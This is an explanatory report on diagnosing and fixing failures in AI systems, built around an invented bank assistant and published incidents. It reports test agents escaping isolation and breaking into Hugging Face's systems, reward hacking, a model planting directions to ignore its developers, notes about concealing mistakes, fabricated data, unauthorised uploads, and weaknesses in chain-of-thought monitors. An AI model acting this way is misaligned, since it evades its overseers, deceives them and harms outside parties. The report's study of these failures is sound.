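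A label of this kind identifies an error in a failed run but doesn't establish that the error caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate faults, and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. An engineer who read only the failed GPT-OSS-120B runs would blame verification nearly every time, although half of the successful runs had the same flaw.

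Other researchers try to locate the error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems. It calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and uses the earliest if there are several. That error may not be where the run first went off course, a distinction that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) draws. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the cases, about 27 minutes per case, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

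The best results in that study were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and only 14.2% for the exact step. Later methods have done much better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a model tools to build a map of how each step influenced later ones, and then to check the map against the log. The accuracy for the exact step now looks like this:

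| Method | Automatically generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the original study, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 reading the raw log, 2026 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 with an influence map, 2026 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

With the map, the model named the right agent in 71.2% and 63.8% of cases respectively. The improvement began early: Bakish and colleagues list two other methods from 2025 that found the exact step in 47.5% and 51.6% of cases on the generated systems. Much of the gain over the original study came without any map, and weaker models benefited more from help with the log. Merely grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 20.6% to 48.4% on the generated systems. The hand-built system is probably closer to what a company would run, and there the best method still misses the step in seven cases out of ten. (That part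 of the benchmark has only 58 cases, so small differences between methods mean little.)

Some scores overstate how well a method finds the step that caused a failure. On Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, is right 67% to 96% of the time, mostly because the labels place an agent's failure at the point where it gives up. On failures where replay can confirm the decisive step, the rule does about as well as guessing. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best such rule. Several published systems still beat such rules on other benchmarks.

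Human disagreement also limits these tests. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators working independently reached an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement. A program that matched one annotator's answers perfectly would therefore still differ from another's in some cases.

Who&When Pro avoids this problem by creating failures with a known cause. Its developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed, which gave them 12,326 cases, according to *ReCast* (2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution on the single-agent cases is nearly saturated. But these failures each have one decisive error by design, while naturally occurring failures can have several, which can make attribution harder. The method in *AgentEval* (2026) attributed 28% of failures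 wrongly, and in 41% of those errors, independent problems had converged on a single step.

Automation is more promising when it proposes a cause and then tests it. *DoVer* (2025) edits the suspected step and replays the run from there. This turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes on two sets of general-assistant tasks, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. Luan and colleagues found that 6.9% of failed tasks succeed on an ordinary rerun, which suggests that the edits did more than give the agent another chance, though the systems differ. A successful replay still does not prove that the edited step was the only cause. *TrajAudit* (2026), which corrected labelled steps in failed coding runs, claims only that such a step lies on a path to the failure.

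### Language models investigating software faults

Language models can also investigate failures in ordinary software, where researchers usually know the right answer because they caused the fault. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 300 faults from two cloud applications, in 48,000 runs. The best model's top three guesses included the correct location and type of fault 36% of the time on the simpler application and 9% on the harder one, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing. The researchers also catalogued 16 kinds of reasoning error, including inventing evidence, fixating on an early idea, and blaming the component that reported a symptom.

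Those were fairly small or old models, and newer ones do much better. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 investigations of 500 faults by AI agents. They ran nine agent frameworks with one Qwen model, and one of those frameworks again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents named the right service in 42.6% to 90.0% of cases, and the one using Sonnet scored highest.

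The agents were much worse at explaining how the fault had spread. Lu and colleagues scored the links that each agent drew between services from 0 to 1, deducting for missing and false links. The average score never exceeded 0.67, even when the agent had named the right service. An operator who needs to find the amplifier has to know the fault's path as well as its starting point.

Of the failed investigations with Qwen, 68% included an untested claim that two services were linked, and 52% included no comparison between the incident and a healthy period. Agents using Sonnet gathered more evidence, but in 86% of their failures they drew the wrong conclusion from a measurement about which side of a service call was at fault. Lu and colleagues then added prompts and tools that made the agents check for such lapses, and accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all 14 configurations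 they tried. Human investigators could use the same checks.

The bank should not expect 90%. In these experiments, somebody had broken a particular service, while at the bank every service was working.

There is less evidence from real investigations. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, had GPT-5.4 write 120 reports on two real test failures at Westermo, a maker of network equipment. A single agent took about 40 seconds per report. The six practitioners who assessed a sample of the reports liked the sections that pointed them to relevant log entries. They found the model's stated confidence hard to interpret, and they worried that a plausible but wrong cause would keep influencing the investigation after they had put the report aside. The study is too small to establish how often this happens, but their worry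 is a good reason to read the evidence before the conclusion.

### Asking the model why

An assistant's own explanation of an error is weak evidence of the cause. If asked why it told a patient that there was no appeal, it will probably give a clear and apologetic answer, but the model doesn't keep a record of the computation that produced the earlier reply. It generates an explanation from the text of the conversation, much as it would for a conversation that another model had written.

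That text can be misleading. In one of Wu's incidents, monitoring software stored an alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the user later asked about something else, the model's reply included a claim that it had received a follow-up task from the alert, and instructions for carrying it out.

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, but it can still leave out what influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models were then more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written reasoning justified the choice on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern.

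A patient's complaint, or an engineer's "why did you get this wrong?", also presupposes an error, which can lead the model to admit one even if its reply was correct. The bank can check for this by asking the same question about a correct reply. If the assistant admits to a mistake there too, its admissions are weak evidence of real mistakes.

The assistant's explanation can still suggest a possible cause. If it points to the outdated help page, the engineers should remove the page and run the conversation another 200 times. They should also test the instruction in the prompt, even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

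## What published investigations found and changed

The bank's engineers can rerun a conversation two hundred times and remove one suspected cause at a time. Companies that investigate real failures usually face several simultaneous changes, incomplete records and customers who want an immediate fix. OpenAI and Anthropic have still published accounts detailed enough to compare the causes they named with the fixes they chose. These are the companies' own accounts, and outside researchers have examined only part of one incident.

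### An update that did well in trials

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Staff edited the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

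OpenAI responded quickly, but the first warning came before the release. Some of the expert testers who try each new model said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the standard evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked it.

During training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

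The evidence for this is thin, and OpenAI calls it an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, so the explanation depends on how the changes combined. OpenAI could test it by retraining the update without the ratings, then without each of the other changes, and measuring sycophancy each time, but it has published no such experiment.

The reasons nobody stopped the release are clearer. OpenAI's release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy. Its trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in it.

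OpenAI's first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and more guardrails for honesty. The fuller account focuses on the release process. OpenAI would add a sycophancy evaluation, give expert testers more weight, and let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. The account partly blames the ratings signal but lists no change to it. These release checks should help OpenAI catch another sycophantic update, but they don't make training less likely to produce one.

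### A workaround that hid another fault

Three faults overlapped at Anthropic in the summer of 2025, one of which misrouted requests. Users began complaining of worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and did not open an investigation until late that month. It deployed a fix for the misrouting on 4 September, thirty days after that fault began.

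The second fault, a bad server setting, lasted eight days and occasionally made very unlikely words likely. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third had a history going back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that some servers occasionally dropped the most probable next word at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to parts of the calculation that ran at different numerical precisions. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, which now reached users.

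The engineers had found a real cause of the original problem. Their mistake was to assume that the workaround did nothing else.

The evidence for this fault is the strongest in any of these cases. Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the wrong result on the affected chips and gave the right one on an ordinary processor, and sent it to the people who had designed the shortcut. The evidence about which models the fault affected is weaker, because Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 but inferred its effect on Opus 3 from user reports consistent with it.

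Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency. This is a structural fix because the faulty code no longer runs at any batch size. Anthropic also added a test for out-of-place characters to its release process.

Detection was harder to fix. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake and completes the task. The company promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

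### Three changes to a coding agent

Less than six months later, users of Claude Code began to complain, and Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first. This time the causes were in the software around the model, so evaluations designed to find faulty servers had little chance of finding them. Anthropic eventually blamed the three changes mentioned earlier:

| Change | Reason for it | How long it lasted | Why checks didn't stop it |
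|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | Long waits made the program seem frozen | 34 days | Tests showed slightly worse results, and Anthropic accepted the trade |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | Cheaper and faster to resume | 15 days | The bug needed an hour's idleness, and other experiments hid it |
| Length limits in the system prompt | The new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy | 4 days | Weeks of tests showed no decline |

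The first change worked as its designers intended, but customers objected and Anthropic reversed it. Anthropic had misjudged how much quality people would give up for speed, so a search for a broken component would have found nothing.

Under the length limits, the model was supposed to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. To find the limits' effect, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction immediately.

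This is the right kind of evidence, but a drop this small needs a large test, and Anthropic doesn't give the size of the test. If the evaluation had 1,000 tasks and the model normally passed 70% of them, chance alone would produce a drop of three percentage points about 7% of the time, and more often if engineers looked at several evaluations and reported the worst. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in both models, and removing two sentences from a prompt is an easy precaution either way.

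The idle-session bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the other relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. The company is therefore giving its reviewer more code to read. This is sensible, but finding one known bug doesn't show how many others the reviewer would miss, or how often it would object to sound code.

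Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

The company did not show that these three changes account for all the complaints. Some customers doubted that they did, including one quoted by Fortune (2026) who appreciated the postmortem but did not trust that Anthropic had resolved every issue. One way to check would be to count the complaints from sessions that none of the three changes had affected.

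### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability shared information on an unauthorised message board, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion began on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

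Staff had seen signs of trouble well before that, as the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 sets out:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Use of the message board, and internet access that the rules forbade | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the board or understand its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
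| 5 July | An outage, then evidence that agents had taken over a shared server | Rebuilt the server, withdrew credentials, blocked the known route and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The repair of 5 and 6 July closed only the route that agents had used to take over the server. The server could still reach the internet, and the agents could still reach the server. By 8 July the agents had internet access again through a different flaw.

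OpenAI names several causes, including a security weakness. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it installed software through a shared server that did. The evidence for this is good because OpenAI could reconstruct events from its logs, and the server software's developer worked with the company to reproduce the flaws and check the repairs.

The causes within the models are harder to establish. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets used the board more. But hard tasks tend to involve longer reasoning, and the published figures don't separate the two effects. Engineers could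 separate them by giving agents the same large budget on tasks they can solve.

OpenAI also blames training. When it reviewed old training runs, it found that models had sometimes earned rewards by getting around the limits of a task, and that this behaviour had increased during a run that contributed to the main model involved. These findings fit that explanation, but nobody has trained a comparable model without those rewards to see whether it behaves differently.

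The technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions to the test. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to review the models' behaviour, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. If they are right, hiding the answers more securely would do little to stop agents that already have an answer and are trying to find out how it will be scored.

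Finally, OpenAI had run the test without most of the safeguards in its customers' products, to measure the models' full capabilities. It later built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. With the system prompt and harness used in ChatGPT, that tendency "can drop over 100x", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Because the prompt and harness changed together, the figure doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

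The largest gap concerns the employees who saw the message board and let the work continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the technical report contains none of their reasoning. They may have lacked the authority to stop a test, thought the behaviour harmless or feared delaying a release, and each cause would need a different remedy. OpenAI says it is still reviewing this part of the response. METR and Redwood can't supply the missing reasoning because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the earlier warnings. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't check whether the instructions contributed.

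### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes as it works. The company says that if the current system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible because OpenAI already had monitors of this kind, and the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI did not run the monitors on these evaluations, so extending them there is a reasonable fix.

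But OpenAI says that, for its review of past runs, it used the investigation's findings to make the monitors better at detecting the behaviour in this incident. If the deployed system benefited from the same work, its success on this incident is poor evidence of how well it would do on new cases. A fairer test would freeze the monitor and run it on held-out cases.

OpenAI also doesn't say how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it checked 100,000 runs a day and wrongly gave 0.1% of them its most severe rating, staff would receive 100 false alerts a day, or about one every 14 minutes. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so they could have about two alerts open at any moment. People who receive false alerts that often tend to start dismissing alerts.

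An alert also has to lead somebody to stop the test. A security tool alerted staff on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. They correctly traced the activity to the hacking test and let it continue. Another team had noticed the message board in May. An extra day's warning in July would have helped only if the people who received it had responded differently.

The 30-minute rule is therefore at least as important as the monitor. An unresolved alert now leads to a pause by default, whereas in June the test continued. The rule still depends on people following a procedure under pressure, and OpenAI is working on a check that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody responds. OpenAI could test the procedure now by sending responders a realistic false alert and timing what they do.

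### A configuration error

In a related series of incidents, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking by their models during tests overseen by Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security risks. Bloomberg reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference that staff had not isolated the tests as intended. He attributed this to human error and time pressure, and said that the models had not subverted any safeguards. The repair was "actually very straightforward", and Irregular made it the same day.

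This may well be true, and the failed isolation was a real cause, because the models could not have reached outside systems if it had worked. These incidents also differ from OpenAI's, where agents found ways past controls that were switched on. But correcting a setting prevents only the failures that come from that setting, and removing a root cause should prevent more.

An investigator would ask why the tests could start without anyone confirming that the isolation worked. A short program could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and block the test if it succeeded. This check would also catch future wrong settings, whatever their cause. Irregular would also need to explain why no alarm stopped a test once a model had reached the internet, and whether the developers had checked the environment themselves or relied on Irregular. Time pressure needs a separate remedy,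 because people in a hurry will make other mistakes.

The explanation also leaves out that the models attacked real systems once they could reach them. As with the bank's outdated help page and the instruction in its prompt, changing either the models' access or their behavior could have prevented the harm, so identifying one cause does not rule out the other. The models' behavior matters more because Lahav himself and the UK's AI Security Institute have argued that controlled internet access may be the best way to test some models. Testers who allow that access give up some isolation and rely more on monitoring and on the models not attacking the systems they can reach.

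Bloomberg notes that Lahav has disclosed few technical details, and that his 11,000-word post in August did not cover them. Outsiders can't tell whether Irregular made one mistake or several, or whether it has since added any check of the kind described here.

### Six more incidents, and a deadline

OpenAI's disclosures have sometimes come late, too. In early September 2026, it acknowledged that it had not told the public that its agents had posted to outside websites. Independent researchers had already found about 17,000 of the posts on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

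On 16 September, the company published a set of procedures for such disclosures in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six new incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model inserted directions to ignore its developers' messages into 27 summaries of its own work.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes for later stages of its work about concealing mistakes and inventing missing data. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* gives the rate as roughly 2% of the model's internal summaries.
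- A model looked for exposed access keys on a public site, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
- Models twice uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, in order to cite them or use an image search.
- Models in separate training exercises exchanged requests and answers through the shared software server.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public websites, despite an instruction to use only local files.

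In the last of these, the agents broke a written rule that a hard check on uploads could have enforced.

Any employee can now flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other companies, take longer, and Fried and Sabin give no deadline for them. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

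The slow track would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, the most serious case so far, though OpenAI disclosed its involvement the day after discovering it. The deadlines also don't make anyone notice a failure sooner. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the uploads to October 2025, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says OpenAI discovered it on 25 May 2026. It therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, and nearly four more passed before publication. A deadline of six business days would have removed most of the delay between discovery and publication.

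The deadlines are also voluntary. No US law requires such disclosures, according to Fortune (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. OpenAI's limit of twelve business days is at least 16 calendar days, which is longer than the EU's 15, but OpenAI's reports are public, while a report to a regulator may stay confidential.

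Publishing early can make these cases harder to learn from, because a prompt report may describe a failure before anyone knows its cause. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* lists what each report will cover, including what happened, any harm and how the company found out. OpenAI's head of alignment research told Fried and Sabin that, across the six cases, models had improved faster than expected and the company had lacked sufficient security controls. OpenAI can add controls, but unexpectedly fast progress is more like the hospital's change of processor, in that it will happen again and the system has to withstand it.

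### The causes they named and the fixes they chose

Engineers generally removed faults they could reproduce on demand. Anthropic corrected its routing, replaced the faulty calculation and repaired the handling of idle sessions. When the suspected cause was in training, the evidence was weaker and the fixes addressed that cause less directly. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's problems to reward signals, but most of its specific commitments concerned evaluations and release decisions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did set out to change training, for example by rewarding models that stop when a task is impossible, although much of that work was still under way when it reported.

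All four company accounts include new tests, and all but the one on GPT-4o include new monitoring. Both can reveal a failure sooner, but they stop it only if a person or a hard check acts on the result. Written rules for models are much rarer, perhaps because these companies can change the model or the software around it. A bank that rents its model can't always do that.

In the table, staffing includes the procedures that people follow, and written rules include only those for models. Rollbacks and shutdowns, which contain the harm, have their own row.

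| Kind of change | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude's servers, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 | Hugging Face incident, 2026 | Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback or shutdown | Return to the previous model | Reversal of the bad server setting and the new word-selection code | Return to longer reasoning by default | Shutdown of the test and the models involved; pause in some training | None reported |
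| Design | None reported | Correct routing; exact calculation in place of the shortcut | Repair of the idle-session bug | Stronger isolation; removal of the shared server from the test environment; tighter limits on internet access | Correct isolation settings |
| Hard check | "Guardrails" for honesty, of unspecified kind | None reported | Limits on which model a prompt change can reach | Firewalls; a block on launching the test; automatic termination (in development) | None reported |
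| Written rule | Emergency edit to the system prompt | None reported | Removal of the length limits; guidance on model-specific changes in the file that Claude Code reads | Prompt safeguards for work that resumes | None reported |
| Retraining | Better training techniques (promised) | None reported | None reported | Rewards for stopping safely; training to distrust unauthorised instructions; more safety data | None reported |
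| Test | Sycophancy evaluation; broader evaluations and user trials | Check for out-of-place characters; more sensitive evaluations | Evaluations for every prompt change; line-by-line removal; more context for code review | Automated attacks on OpenAI's own environment; wider evaluations of model behaviour | None reported |
| Monitoring | None reported | Continuous evaluation of live systems; better tools for investigating user reports | Trial periods and gradual release | Monitoring of models' reasoning; extra sensors and tripwires; automatic alerts | None reported |
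| Staffing | Power to block a release over behaviour; more weight for expert testers; fuller release notes | None reported | More staff on the public version; a new channel for explaining decisions | Round-the-clock response; the 30-minute rule; clearer authority to stop work; staff moved to safety; disclosure deadlines | None reported |

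## Choosing the kind of fix

The bank's engineers have traced the wrongful blocks to lost payment history, and the false denials to an outdated help page combined with an instruction to give definite answers. They still have to choose a kind of fix, from redesigning the software to emailing everyone. They can rank the options by how much each depends on a person or a model consistently doing the right thing.

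### A ranking from hospitals

Patient-safety investigators have ranked fixes by strength since 2001, when the US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted a ranking that other industries had long used to protect workers. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) divides fixes into three groups. Stronger actions include tubing that physically cannot connect to the wrong device. Checklists, extra staff and software alerts are intermediate, while warnings, new policies and training are weaker. The foundation wants every investigation to produce at least one action from the top two groups, and accepts weaker ones as temporary measures.

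The reasoning is sensible, because staff leave or forget their training, while the tubing still fits only one socket. But the evidence is weaker. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of hospital investigations, found no study with comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one study, local managers said 84% of 277 actions had made things better or much better, but they were judging changes in their own hospitals. In another, similar incidents recurred despite several investigations.

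Some research also treats the ranking as if it measured effectiveness. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* labels recommendations strong, medium or weak and uses the label to represent their likely effectiveness. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* found that most proposals were weak, vague or lacked a specific action. Such ratings show which fixes hospitals choose but don't measure how well they work.

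An equivalent ranking for AI systems might look like this, with rough timings for the invented bank:

| Kind of fix | Example at the bank | What it depends on | Time to make; ease of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard by design | Keep a merchant's history when it changes processor | Nobody, once it works | Weeks; hard |
| Hard check | Stop any reply that denies an appeal exists | A programmer who anticipated the case | Days; easy |
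| Human review | Have staff look at blocks on familiar merchants | A person's attention, every time | Days, then a permanent cost; easy |
| Retraining | Add the wrongful blocks to the training data | The model learning the intended lesson | Weeks; easy if the old version survives |
| Prompt revision or written rule | "Tell customers how to appeal" | The model following it in each conversation | Minutes; easy |
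| Reminder | Ask the merchant team to report processor changes | People remembering it months later | Minutes; nothing to undo |

Hospitals put staff training near the bottom, but retraining ranks above a written rule here because a model's training persists from one customer to the next. The order of the middle rows is a judgement, though, and a good written rule can be better than a bad check.

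### Redesign and hard checks

A redesign removes the conditions that produce the failure. If the bank deletes the outdated help page, the assistant can't repeat the information on it. Redesigns can go wrong when engineers don't know everything the old part did, as with the workaround at Anthropic that had also been hiding a second fault.

A hard check leaves the hazard in place and intercepts the result. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines such checks for agents in three parts: a triggering event, a condition, and a response. In its example, the event is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to pause and ask the user. The software determines when to ask, so the check doesn't depend on the model recalling the rule.

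The researchers tested the method on an agent that controls a robot, using ten categories of hazardous household task. Without the checks, the agent carried out between 15% and 79% of the tasks in nine categories and none in the tenth. With the checks, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any category. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%. The researchers had written the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, which helps explain why the checks stopped every hazardous task, whereas an operator has to write checks without knowing every hazard in advance.

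Hard checks wrongly flag some harmless cases that resemble harmful ones. In a second test, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions, and their checks flagged 333 of its programs. The researchers inspected these and judged 58 of them harmless (17%), including every flagged program in four of the risk categories. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns a software project's written instructions into checks. Reviewers confirmed 82.8% of the 384 flagged violations they examined, so again about one flag in six was wrong. The share of wrong flags could be higher in ordinary use than in Wang and colleagues' test, where every program came from a risky instruction.

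Some of these errors are deliberate. If an instruction says to use pnpm, a tool for installing software packages, Sharma's system blocks three rival tools throughout the project, even if the instruction was meant for only one folder. Sharma argues that developers can overrule a wrong block, while a missed violation may go unnoticed. That is reasonable for programmers but not for bank customers, who can't overrule a block on a payment.

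The bank's filter for false denials would have the same weakness. If it stops any reply containing "cannot appeal", it will also stop "You cannot appeal by phone, but you can appeal online." Suppose a better filter catches 95% of false denials and wrongly stops 1% of acceptable replies. With 20,000 conversations a month and a failure rate of 8%, it stops 1,520 false denials and 184 acceptable replies. Once the bank deletes the outdated page and the failure rate drops to 0.5%, the filter stops 95 false denials and 199 acceptable replies. About two-thirds of the replies it stops are now acceptable, although it still catches 95% of false denials and wrongly stops 1% of acceptable replies.

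### Review and retraining

Human review can handle cases that no programmer anticipated, but reviewers get tired and start to approve everything. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, cites research in which users approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. The bank could measure its own reviewers' attention by occasionally including a case they should refuse.

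In the hospital ranking, having two nurses calculate a dose independently is an intermediate action, while having one nurse check a colleague's calculation is a weaker one. The bank's reviewers should therefore decide whether a payment looks fraudulent before they see the classifier's score.

Review also takes a lot of staff time. At three minutes each, reviewing the 6,000 payments the bank normally blocks in a week would take 300 hours, or about eight full-time staff. Reviewing only the blocks where a familiar merchant had changed processor would have taken 17 hours in the week of the incident.

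Retraining adjusts a model's weights until it gives better answers on a set of examples. It can improve answers in cases that no rule covers, but engineers can't specify how far the change will spread. If the bank adds its 340 wrongful blocks to the training data as legitimate payments, the classifier may learn that a merchant's history matters more than its processor. But it may also learn that the new processors are safe, and miss fraud at every other merchant that uses them. An assistant trained on corrected answers about appeals might start to offer appeals where none exist.

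If OpenAI is right that users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, the model is a real example of training that changed more than intended. A retrained model therefore needs tests on much more than the failure that prompted the retraining.

### How a written rule works

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, based on the text it has received. A written rule becomes part of that text and changes how likely different replies are, but it rarely makes any reply impossible.

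Suppose a rule about appeals cuts the odds of a false denial to a tenth of what they were. In a typical conversation, where the assistant would have failed 8% of the time (odds of 8 to 92), the rule lowers the failure rate to 0.9%. If the patient quotes the old help page, the assistant might have failed 50% of the time, and the same rule lowers this only to 9%. (A real rule may not change the odds by the same factor in every conversation.) The bank should therefore test a rule on the hardest conversations as well as the typical ones.

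The wording of a rule also matters. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a set of rules cut the average length of a model's programs from 1,040.6 to 454.1 characters on 40 tasks. Removing the rules one category at a time showed that those about the form of the output mattered most. Rules about process and budget made the programs slightly longer. The test covered one older model, GPT-4.1-mini, and measured only length. Still, it suggests that "include the link to the appeals form" is a better rule than "take care when discussing blocked payments".

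Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested whether a rule can overcome strong evidence pointing the other way. They built a small web application in which all six existing functions followed the same convention, such as returning an identifier as a number. They then asked coding agents to add a seventh function that was meant to follow a different convention, such as returning the identifier as text. The tests accepted either form, so an agent could pass them without doing what the researchers wanted.

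| Guidance | Runs that passed the tests and used the wanted form |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

Each row pools 15 runs for each combination of two agents and two choices of form. The code example worked in all 30 runs with GPT-6 Sol but in only eight of 30 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhu and colleagues explain that an example is just one more precedent competing with the six already in the code. The written rule named the wanted form and said that it took precedence over the existing code. The study didn't test the rule without that statement of priority, so it's unclear whether naming the form alone would have worked as well.

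The result also held in four real open-source projects, where a rule in the agent's automatically loaded instruction file raised success from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120. This tested only one coding choice and may not carry over exactly to customer service. But the bank's outdated page resembles the existing code in these experiments, so a rule for the assistant should say that the rule takes precedence over the help pages.

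A rule can do damage even when the model follows it. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules. One rule required idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request and avoid acting on it twice. Another required the agents to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify such keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. The fourth, Codex CLI, added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, which suggests that the rules caused the drop.

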